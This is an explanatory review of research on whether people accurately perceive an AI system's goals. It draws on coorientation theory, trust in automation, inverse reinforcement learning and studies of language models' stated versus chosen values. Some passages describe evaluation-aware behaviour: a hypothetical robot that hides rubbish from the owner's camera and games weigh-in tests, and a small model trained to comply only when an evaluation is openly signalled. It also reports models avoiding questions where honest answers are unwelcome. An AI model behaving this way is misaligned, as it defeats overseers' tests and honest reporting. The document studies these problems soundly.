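# Whether People Correctly Judge That an AI System Shares Their Goals

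## What it means for perceived and actual agreement to match

An AI system that acts for someone, such as by answering email or steering a car, pursues some outcomes over others, and the person usually has a belief about which ones. Actual agreement is how close the system's goals are to the person's own, and perceived agreement is how close the person believes they are. People decide what to hand over, check or switch off based on their beliefs, but what then happens to them depends on the system's actual goals.

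*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which perceived and actual agreement differ. A digital assistant handles a thesis supervisor's correspondence while the supervisor is away. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency. The supervisor values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the supervisor's name and cites the supervisor's rules. But the supervisor would have granted this request, because the emergency is so severe that care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had the supervisor's past decisions but not the reasons for them. If it had also handled the earlier requests, each refusal would have matched the supervisor's own decision, and a supervisor who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

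### Goals, values and preferences

A *value* is a lasting priority, such as fairness or care for students, that guides a person across situations. A *goal* is an outcome that a person or system pursues in a given situation, such as getting this student through the emergency with a finished thesis. A *preference* is a ranking of the options in a particular choice, such as granting the extension rather than refusing it. Hegemann and colleagues took this hierarchy from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers which found that researchers use the three words interchangeably. Hegemann and colleagues also cite a review of 94 papers by Smart and colleagues, which found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of values.

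The substitution is risky because several values can lead to the same choice. As McKinlay and colleagues point out, someone who inspects a goal may not see the values that produced it. The supervisor's past refusals fit a person who always puts consistency first just as well as one who does so only in ordinary cases.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. Its 121 participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values favored and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option. Participants most often chose the third as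 the adviser they would ask, in 40% of selections, about 8 percentage points more than the chatbot that matched them on both decision and reasons. So agreement on reasons can attract people even when they are advised against the decision their values favor. However, the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought a chatbot shared their goals. They also set how far each chatbot agreed with a participant using the questionnaire, and the participant might well have decided a dilemma differently from what the scores implied.

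### Whose goals, and who judges

In the thesis case, the student, the supervisor and the university may all want different things. The company that built the assistant may have wanted it to follow precedent, in which case the refusal was a success. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, lists users, developers, organizations and governments among the parties a system might agree with, and notes that many papers refer only to humans in general.

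Even for one person, it is ambiguous what an AI system should align with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possibilities: the person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those shown by behavior), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and informed), interests, and values. The assistant followed the supervisor's revealed preferences but missed the supervisor's intention, so the unwanted email would have received a perfect score on a test that compared it with the supervisor's earlier decisions.

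Users and developers also judge from different positions. Users can see a system's behavior but not its internal objectives, as Hegemann and colleagues stress. Developers know what they meant to build and can run tests, but the system may not turn out as they intended. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, distinguishes the values that designers intend from the values that a system realizes in use, and lists design flaws, unintended consequences and societal biases among the reasons they diverge. A developer may correctly judge that a system pursues the goals its designers intended and still not know whether it pursues what a given user wants. Any comparison of perceived with actual agreement therefore has to use the same person's goals for both.

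### The coorientation model

Communication researchers met this problem decades ago in pairs of people. In 1953 Theodore Newcomb described two people, A and B, who each hold a view of some object X and who each have reason to find out the other's view. McLeod and Chaffee turned the idea into a measurement scheme in the early 1970s, the coorientation model. Eveland and Hutchens (2012), in *The Political Coorientation of Young Adults in Voluntary Associations*, set out how it works. A researcher asks each person for their own view of X and for their estimate of the other's view, then compares the answers:

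- *Agreement* compares A's own view with B's own view.
- *Congruency* compares A's own view with A's estimate of B's view. This is perceived agreement.
- *Accuracy* compares A's estimate of B's view with B's own view.

Agreement is the same for both people, while each has their own congruency and accuracy. *Causal Analysis of Coorientation Variables Using a Non-Experimental, Longitudinal Design* (Brown, McLeod and others, 1976) adds that congruency belongs to one individual, whereas agreement and accuracy belong to the pair, whose members may be unaware of either. A survey of A alone can therefore measure A's congruency. Measuring accuracy requires data from both people, which is probably why, as Eveland and Hutchens observe, few studies of political perception within pairs have done it.

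When B is an AI system, the comparison needs the user's goals, the user's belief about the system's goals, and the system's goals. The system may also hold an estimate of the user's goals, but it can estimate them accurately without sharing them. A car could record exactly how much its driver cares about comfort and still put speed first. In the original setting, McLeod and Chaffee could ask B and take the answer as B's view, but an AI system's account of its own goals needs checking against its behavior, which rarely settles what those goals are.

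We assume for now that the system's goals are known. A driver divides 100 points among four outcomes according to how much each should count on a trip. The driver rides in two cars that weight these outcomes differently from how the driver believes they do.

| Weights | Safety | Comfort | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast car, as the driver believes | 45 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
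| Fast car, in fact | 20 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Soft car, as the driver believes | 50 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Soft car, in fact | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

A simple measure of the distance between two rows is the sum of the absolute differences, which runs from 0 (identical) to 200 (nothing in common). For the fast car, perceived disagreement is 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 10, so the driver thinks the car nearly shares their goals. Actual disagreement is 30 + 20 + 50 + 0 = 100. The error of belief, which is the distance between what the driver believes about the car and the truth, is 25 + 25 + 50 + 0 = 100.

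The soft car is the more instructive example. Perceived disagreement is 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 = 40, and actual disagreement is 20 + 20 + 0 + 0 = 40, so the driver judges the amount of disagreement correctly. But the error of belief is 20 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 80, because the driver thinks the car gives up comfort for speed when it actually gives up safety for comfort. Such a driver would watch the speedometer and overlook that the car brakes too gently.

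"Matching" therefore has two senses, the right amount of agreement and the right picture of the goals, and they are not equally demanding. Write *P* for perceived disagreement, *A* for actual disagreement and *E* for the error of belief. Because the measure is a distance, *E* can never be smaller than the gap between *P* and *A*, nor larger than their sum:

|*A* − *P*| ≤ *E* ≤ *A* + *P*

If the picture is right, *E* is zero and the two amounts must match. But the amounts can also match when the picture is wrong. For the soft car, both amounts are 40 and *E* is 80, the largest value those amounts allow (40 + 40). A study that measures only the two amounts can therefore prove that people are mistaken, but it cannot prove that they are right unless both amounts are zero.

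The result does not depend on this choice of measure. Brown reports that McLeod and colleagues preferred correlations to difference scores because they considered correlations more reliable and valid when the list of items is long enough. For the soft car, the driver's own weights correlate at 0.64 with both the believed weights and the real ones, but the believed and real weights correlate with each other at −0.09.

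Accuracy scores can mislead too. A driver who assumes that every car shares the driver's own weights perceives no disagreement, so the driver's error equals the actual disagreement. That driver will score as accurate in a car that happens to agree and inaccurate in one that does not. McLeod and Chaffee complained, in a passage that Eveland and Hutchens quote, that people's perceptions of others are seldom more accurate than chance or than projection of their own views. Eveland and Hutchens also cite a 1995 study by Huckfeldt and Sprague, in which people were right about an acquaintance's vote about 90% of the time when both backed the same candidate and only about 60% of the time when they did not. Projection alone would produce this kind of gap. High accuracy among satisfied users of a well-behaved system is therefore weak evidence that they would notice a badly behaved one.

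### Two directions of error

The driver of the fast car thinks the car agrees with them when it does not. If the believed and real weights were swapped, the driver would instead miss agreement that exists. Perceived disagreement would be 100 and actual disagreement 10, but the error of belief would still be 100. Although the errors are the same size, their consequences are likely to differ. A driver who wrongly sees agreement lets the car keep driving, while one who misses it keeps taking the wheel from a car that was doing what they wanted, or never buys the car.

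Both errors can occur at once and cancel out in the total. In the soft car, the driver is content about safety even though the car's weight for it is 20 points too low, and worried about speed even though the car's weight for it matches the driver's own. A single question about how well the car shares the driver's priorities would reveal neither mistake.

When people discover that they have made either error about each other, they tend to start a conversation. In a 1971 experiment by Stamm and Pearce, which Brown describes, participants who expected to agree with a partner and learned that they did not were more likely to communicate with the partner than those whose expectation proved correct. The same held for participants who expected disagreement and learned that they agreed, though later experiments by the same researchers gave less consistent results. But someone has to discover the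 error first, and the supervisor in the thesis case may never read the sent mail.

### Trust in competence and belief in shared goals

Belief in shared goals is one ingredient of trust, and a person can trust a system without much of that belief. Trust has a much larger literature. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account for machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It bases trust on *performance* (what the automation does and how reliably), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers made it). Belief in shared goals falls under purpose, which corresponds to benevolence in research on trust between people, meaning the extent to which the other party's motives align with one's own.

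Lee and See's standard for *appropriate* trust, however, is capability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. This standard misses the driver's mistake about the fast car. The driver may be right that the car is superb at getting across town quickly, but wrong about the goal that skill serves. A driver can make the opposite mistake about a clumsy car with exactly the driver's weights, because a jerky ride looks like indifference to comfort.

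Capability was a reasonable standard for the machines Lee and See considered. They held that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers, so the question of purpose was largely whether people used the machine as its designers intended. They also warned that people may attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech. People can form beliefs about a machine's purpose on very little evidence. In a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had high trust in its purpose from the start.

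Some recent questionnaires measure beliefs about an AI system's competence and its goals separately. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant on a social media platform, asks users whether the assistant has the expertise for its task and whether it has their best interests in mind. Reliance is a poorer measure of whether people think a system shares their goals, because they may use one they think is skilled but indifferent, or decline to use one whose priorities they like. When Park and colleagues asked participants to pick a chatbot for new tasks, they chose none 12% of the time for giving advice and 38% of the time for acting on their behalf, even though one of the three chatbots had matched the participant's measured values in both decision and reasons throughout.

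## What behaviour can reveal about a system's goals

The driver's errors in the last section were easy to compute because a table listed each car's weights. Real drivers have no such table, so they have to infer a car's goals from which way it goes and how hard it brakes. Researchers who want to score a person's beliefs about a system have the same difficulty.

### Many goals fit the same choices

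Inverse reinforcement learning formalises the inference from behaviour to goals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. An algorithm searches for the policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to infer the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is the best possible. The set is large and always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good under it.

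An example shows where the ambiguity comes from. Three routes to work differ only in safety and speed, and a car takes the open route with the highest weighted total of the two. The driver's weights are 50 for safety and 10 for speed, and the fast car's are 20 and 60, as before.

| Route | Safety | Speed | Total by the driver's weights | Total by the fast car's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 9 | 6 | 510 | 540 |
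| Motorway | 8 | 9 | 490 | 700 |
| Back road | 6 | 4 | 340 | 360 |

While the coast road is closed, the fast car and a car with the driver's weights both take the motorway. The motorway beats the back road by 2 points on safety and 5 on speed, so this choice shows only that 2 × (safety weight) + 5 × (speed weight) is not negative. Any two positive weights satisfy that, and a year of motorway trips shows no more than the first trip did. When the coast road opens, the car with the driver's weights switches to it and the fast car does not. Switching gains 1 point of safety and loses 3 of speed, so a car that switches must weight safety at least three times as heavily as speed. Each new kind of choice rules out some weights, but many remain. For example, a car with weights of 70 for safety and 10 for speed would make all the same choices as the driver.

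*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs from left to right, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and missed it. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted every training run equally well, so the developers' only reason to believe the agent's goal was to get the coin was that they had intended it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that a little variety in the coin's position during training was enough to fix the problem. An agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

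Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models, leaving aside whether such models have goals. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tried to recover the reward function used to train a model to be less toxic. Several of the recovered functions separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. The paper treats this variety as a strength because each function brings out something different, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the training rewarded. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that such methods are ambiguous in the same way as the classical ones, and reports sharper reconstructions from a method that gives failures a special role in learning.

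### Two robots that act alike

Suppose one cleaning robot, the remover, aims to get rid of rubbish. Another, the hider, aims to keep rubbish out of view of the camera the owner uses to check the rooms. In every room observed so far, the bin was the easiest place to put rubbish, so either robot would have put it there. The owner is 90% confident that their robot is the remover.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the robot is the remover divided by its probability if the robot is the hider. The owner starts at 9 to 1 that the robot is the remover. Both robots are equally likely to produce another clean room, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. After ten thousand clean rooms, the owner should still be 90% confident. The owner will probably feel surer than that, but the extra confidence is justified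 only about the robot's future behaviour in rooms like these, which it will very likely go on clearing.

Now the owner prepares a room with a large rug, and weighs the bin afterwards to check whether the rubbish went in. Say the remover passes this test 95% of the time, because it occasionally drops things, and the hider passes 5% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the remover by 19, to 171 to 1, and raises confidence to about 99.4%, while a failure divides the odds by 19 and lowers confidence to about 32%. Unlike the ten thousand rooms, this single test helps distinguish the remover from the hider, because their goals lead to different results in it.

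The owner had to think of the hider before designing that test. People who rate an AI system's work from a partial record of what it did are in the position of an owner who never thinks to look under the rug. The test also fails if the hider uses the bin whenever it notices that the scales are out, because it then passes 95% of the time too, and the ratio returns to 1.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that if a system's behaviour can depend on any sign that a test is under way, a finite set of behavioural tests can only place it in a class of systems that behave alike under those tests. Members of the class may differ in any way elsewhere. The dependence need not be strategic, since overfitting to the style of test questions causes the same problem. To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly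 when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. Behavioural tests can still find faults, but under these conditions they cannot prove that a system with no faults on the test has the goal its testers hoped for.

### Goals and mistakes in planning

So far, every system has chosen what was best for its goal. Real systems make mistakes, and a mistake can look like a different goal, as when the clumsy car's jerky ride looked like indifference to comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how bad this problem is. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward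 function whatever, some planner connects the two. The cleaning robot that fills the bin could be any of these:

| What the robot aims at | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Rubbish gone | It picks the best action for its goal |
| Rubbish kept | It picks the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | It runs a fixed routine, whatever its goal |
| Making exactly the movements it makes | It picks whatever scores best at this moment |

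More observation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so a test like the rug would add nothing.

The obvious response is that some of these explanations are silly and a sensible observer would prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that it favors the silly ones. Their argument runs as follows:

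1. Applying a planner to a reward function yields the behavior, and this step takes very little code. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behavior itself.
2. The "nothing" and "exactly the movements" explanations consist of the behavior plus a few instructions. They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged and costs almost no extra code. So a true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
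4. A realistic account of a person is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify each bias. People will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, for example, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human biases. They were writing about AI systems that infer what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. The fourth step could still fail for a simple machine, which may have few biases to describe, though a goal and its opposite would remain tied.

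A poker hand shows how one action can fit two opposite goals. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and thinks, based on the cards, that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by losing to him and thinks, based on his manner, that he has the tens. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one. Inspecting a system's internals may therefore show which goal it has when its behaviour fits more than one, but the inspector has to interpret those internals correctly.

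In ordinary life, though, people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which did not come from observation alone. One common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that an agent is noisily rational, meaning that it makes mistakes but is more likely to take an action the better that action serves its goal. This rules out the robot that wants the rubbish kept and plans as badly as possible. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common assumptions of this kind, and how far real behaviour can depart from an assumption before the inferred goal is wrong.

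This reply seems right, and it applies with some force to AI systems, since a developer knows that training selected for success at something. But assuming competence rules out fewer goals than one might hope. It doesn't separate the hider from the remover, because the hider is also a competent planner. The assumption can also be wrong in a misleading way, because an observer who treats mistakes as random noise will interpret a mistake that always goes in one direction as a sign of preference.

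### Goals stated under a wrong picture of the system

Even a user who sets a system's goal can be mistaken about whether it matches what they want. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives a formal account of how this happens. People decide what to ask for by imagining what the system will do with the request. If they misunderstand what it can do or how it plans, they may state a goal that works badly in practice, even though it would work well if the system were as they imagine.

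Mechergui and Sreedharan use a standard planning problem, which has a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, and a set of actions. Each action requires certain conditions and changes certain facts. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. They keep two versions of the problem, the robot's own and the one the user attributes to the robot. The user's stated goal may be only part of their true goal. They call the stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions that the robot can actually take would achieve it without achieving the true goal.

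In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The user's true goal is tea made from good leaves, but the stated goal is only tea. The user pictures the robot climbing a ladder to reach the good leaves. The real robot cannot climb, and its shortest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard, which achieves the stated goal but not the true one. Before the tea arrived, the user would have said that the robot had exactly the right goal.

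Asking "Is that all you want?" would not have helped, because people do not list things they cannot imagine being otherwise, such as that the tea should contain water. But they can say whether a particular fact matters when asked about it. So Mechergui and Sreedharan have the user describe the plan they expect, and the robot works out what would be true at the end of that plan, given the user's understanding of the world: the tea is made, the good leaves were used, the ladder was used, and the ladder is next to the cupboard. The true goal must include the tea being made, and may include any of the other facts. If the robot can make the whole list true, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those whose answers should be most informative. Once it learns that the ladder does not matter, it can look for another way to reach the good leaves.

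The method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. It saved few questions in small problems about stacking blocks, where there was little to ask about. But the simulated users always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly what each user believed about it, which is knowledge that is hard to get outside a simulation.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) examines a related omission, in which users don't mention steps they consider unavoidable. For example, a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum doesn't know that the city has a metro, and so expects to cross the river and see the city center on the way. A guide that sends the tourist by metro follows the request but misses part of what the tourist wanted.

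Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) proved in *Expectation Alignment* that a user can read a system's reward function and still miss such errors. In one example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has mixed them up. The robot can do nothing after the press, so its reward depends only on which switch it presses. The supervisor would therefore approve only reward functions that send the robot to the unsafe state. The example depends on rewarding the press. If the robot were rewarded for being in the safe state instead, the supervisor would approve the reward function and the robot would press the right switch. This supports the paper's recommendation that a robot should try to infer the outcomes the user expects.

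*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested the approach on language models. The paper's motivating example is a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. In the experiment, models received the user's expected plan, the robot's incomplete goal and both versions of the problem, and had to name the user's full goal. The prompts requested an answer and did not invite questions, and no model asked one. The best result in this setup came from the model Qwen, which got 52% of one set of problems fully correct. Most results were far lower.

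The researchers then told the models to ask questions, which another language model answered in the user's place. On block-stacking problems, the model Gemma got 42% fully right, up from 13%. But Qwen's best result fell from 52% to 37%, and it more often added goals that the user did not have. Some of the simulated user's answers were wrong, which may partly explain Qwen's worse results. The models were also fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

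### Testing for agreement directly

A tester may not need to know which goal a system has, only that this goal will never lead it to act against the tester's. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) asked how to establish this with a short test, like a driving test. They count a robot as exactly aligned with a person if everything it does is optimal by the person's reward function. Many reward functions can lead a robot to behave this way, and the test does not have to tell them apart.

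For an exact test, the tester must know their own reward function, as a set of weights on features such as safety and speed. They must also know the environment well enough to compute the best action in every situation. The test then takes three steps, which the three routes can illustrate:

1. For each situation, compare the best action with each worse one, by the tester's own weights. With all roads open, the driver prefers the coast road to the motorway and to the back road. With the coast road closed, the driver prefers the motorway to the back road.
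2. Turn each comparison into a condition on the car's weights. Preferring the coast road to the motorway requires a safety weight more than three times the speed weight. Preferring the motorway to the back road requires 2 × (safety weight) + 5 × (speed weight) to be positive.
3. Drop every condition that follows from the others. A car that prefers the coast road to the motorway, and the motorway to the back road, must prefer the coast road to the back road, so that comparison can go.

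The two remaining questions make up the whole test. The fast car fails the first because it prefers the motorway to the coast road. In one of Brown and colleagues' own examples, a robot crosses an island grid to reach a goal square without entering the water. Two questions are again enough: does the robot prefer reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and does it prefer land to water?

A car that passes will always choose among these three routes as the driver would, but its goals may still differ. The car with weights of 70 and 10 passes, but if a mountain road opened with 10 for safety and 0 for speed, that car would take it (700 points against 690 for the coast road) and the driver would not (500 against 510). Brown and colleagues also proved that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across an unlimited range of others that share the same reward function,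 provided the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which few testers can.

The guarantee holds if the tester can ask for the robot's reward function, the values it computes from that function, or its preferences between courses of action. A tester who can only watch the robot act has no such guarantee, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of observed actions is enough to verify alignment exactly. They also offered shortcuts, which work well in small simulated worlds but can pass a misaligned robot.

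Even with the right kind of question, the proof assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always takes the best action for its reward function. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it lets the tester extend a few answers to situations outside the test. The proof also assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features that the tester uses. An owner whose features include visible rubbish but not hidden rubbish cannot ask the question that distinguishes a robot that removes rubbish from one that hides it. The robot's answers must also reflect the reward function it acts on.

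Most people could not write down their own weights either, so Brown and colleagues built an approximate test from a person's choices between pairs of simulated drives. When a simulated person made the choices, the best tests classified every car correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot using real people's choices, accuracy was 72%.

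## Systems that were never given an explicit goal

Brown and colleagues' exact test works on a robot that has a reward function and can answer questions about it, but a language model has no such function. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then adjust it so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. These objectives shape the model during training, but nothing computes them when a user later asks it to plan a holiday. A system can also score well in training and still learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

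Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found preferences in 20 language models that the training objectives do not obviously explain. For example, training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks, but when models could choose between a short and a long version of the same task, they tended to choose the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the training objectives to judge whether a model shares a user's goals.

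### Four candidates for the model's goal

A researcher could compare the user's goals with any of the following:

- what the model says it values
- what it chooses
- what its internal workings represent
- what its developer intended

Suppose a doctor has a model read patients' messages, estimate each patient's risk of serious illness and decide who gets an appointment today. The doctor considers a missed illness 19 times as bad as a wasted appointment. The doctor would therefore see anyone with a risk above 5%, because at 5% the expected harm from a missed illness equals the expected harm from a wasted appointment (5 × 19 = 95 × 1). Four researchers each check one candidate.

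| Candidate | What the researcher finds | Implied weight of a missed illness | Same as the doctor's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model says | It reports a weight of 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 | Yes |
| What it chooses | It gives appointments to patients whose risk it puts at 20% or more | 4 to 1 | No, too lax |
| What its internal workings represent | When it writes "20%", its internal states represent a risk of 5% | 19 to 1 | Yes |
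| What its developer intended | The developer wanted appointments for anyone at 1% risk or more | 99 to 1 | No, too cautious |

Judging the model by its choices leads to a different conclusion than judging it by its internal states, because a choice depends on beliefs as well as goals. If those patients' risk really is 20%, the model is misjudging the risk and turning away people the doctor would see. Better risk estimates would fix that, whereas a model that really weighted missed illness at 4 to 1 would need different priorities. The model's own report happens to match its internal states here, but it might have given the same answer if it had only been repeating something the doctor wrote. A doctor who relied on the developer's description would expect a far longer list of appointments than the model produces.

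### When a user can be wrong

Whether the doctor is mistaken also depends on what counts as having a goal. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing that goal and suitable beliefs to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a formal version by MacDermott and colleagues. In that version, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that it turns where a cheese-seeking mouse would.

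On Dennett's view, a user is wrong about a model's goals if a different attribution would predict its behaviour better. The remover and the hider therefore have different goals. But a robot that wants rubbish kept and plans as badly as possible would always act like the remover, so there would be no fact about which of the two an owner had. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same problem for AI systems generally and explains why it is worse for language models than for animals. An observer can assume that a dog wants food and work out what it believes, but has to guess both the goals and the beliefs of a language model.

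Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more basic objection that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer describes the agent and its goals. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering fits the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behaviour does. It is also hard to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues' measure partly fixes the first problem by giving a score of zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. The second problem is less serious in a study of users, because their own goals determine which distinctions matter. The doctor needs to know how the model trades off missed illness against wasted appointments, but does not need a finer description of its goal.

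On a realist view, such as Jerry Fodor's, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and causes behaviour. A user could predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about its goal. Two robots that act alike in every room would have different goals if one represented a clean floor as its target and the other a dirty floor. A user could also be right about the goal and still be surprised by the behaviour. For example, a doctor might know how much weight a model gives to different outcomes but not know where it misjudges risk.

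*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires, both by Fodor's standard and on accounts that look only at dispositions to think and behave. Language agents are programs that use a language model to act on plans and memories written in ordinary language. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises more doubts about language models themselves. Even if they have rich internal representations, these may not count as beliefs or desires unless they guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next.

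A third view is that this instability is real. A language model has learned from the writing of many people and can continue a text in the voice of almost any of them, so the helpful assistant is one role among many. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) cites several writers who warn that a system trained to mimic human language may talk as if it had intentions without having any. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the objection that a model may answer different users inconsistently, but holds that if attributing agency to a system is useful, that is at least good evidence that the agency is real.

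If models only play roles, users are wrong to think that a model has lasting goals that match or oppose their own. They can still be right about the role. For example, they may correctly expect that under the current prompt, the assistant will act like someone who puts patients first. The likely mistake is expecting the same behavior after the prompt changes.

### What models say and what they choose

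The largest study of values in real conversations is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which develops Claude. It sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then listed the values that Claude stated or implied in each. For example, if a user complained about a mismatched job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, that could count as valuing personal agency. The model identified 3,307 values, and the most common were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Human reviewers judged that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time.

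Huang and colleagues found that these values largely fit the developer's aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But they define a value by patterns in the model's answers and make no claim about its internal properties. The values also varied with the task and the user. When a user stressed authenticity, Claude often did too, and it strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations. This variation could be role-playing, but it could also come from a single lasting aim to help, since a human adviser with that aim would stress different things to different clients. Either way, users who hear their own values repeated learn little about what the model would do when they have not stated any. Users stated no values in 55% of the conversations.

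*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) directly compared the values that language models state with the actions they choose. The study paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health and politics, to make 132 scenarios, and took 56 values from a standard psychological theory. For each value in each scenario, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then rated how much they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. The study averaged each model's answers over eight wordings of every prompt.

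The models' stated values conflicted with their choices in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. If a model agreed with three quarters of the values in each task and its answers in the two tasks were unrelated, they would conflict in about 38% of cases, so most models' statements gave some information about their choices. But much of the match came from values that the models endorsed in both tasks. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which here measures how well the two tasks match on the values a model rejects. The scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and random answers would score about 0.3. In nearly all of its conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse.

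Some of these gaps may come from how the actions were written. In one case, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticize members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, rather than always support them. Many loyal people would make the same choice. The models also never carried out the actions they chose, so each choice was in some ways just another statement.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, each model saw 900 pairs of questions and had to answer the question it picked from each pair. In a further analysis, models labelled 514 questions for features such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. The models strongly avoided questions they had themselves rated high on this feature. The estimated effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one from the comparison level about one time in seven. The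 models agreed only moderately on the labels, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A model could sincerely report that it values honesty and answer every question honestly, yet avoid the questions where honesty is least welcome. A user might see this when an agent picks its own tasks, but not if the user always sets them.

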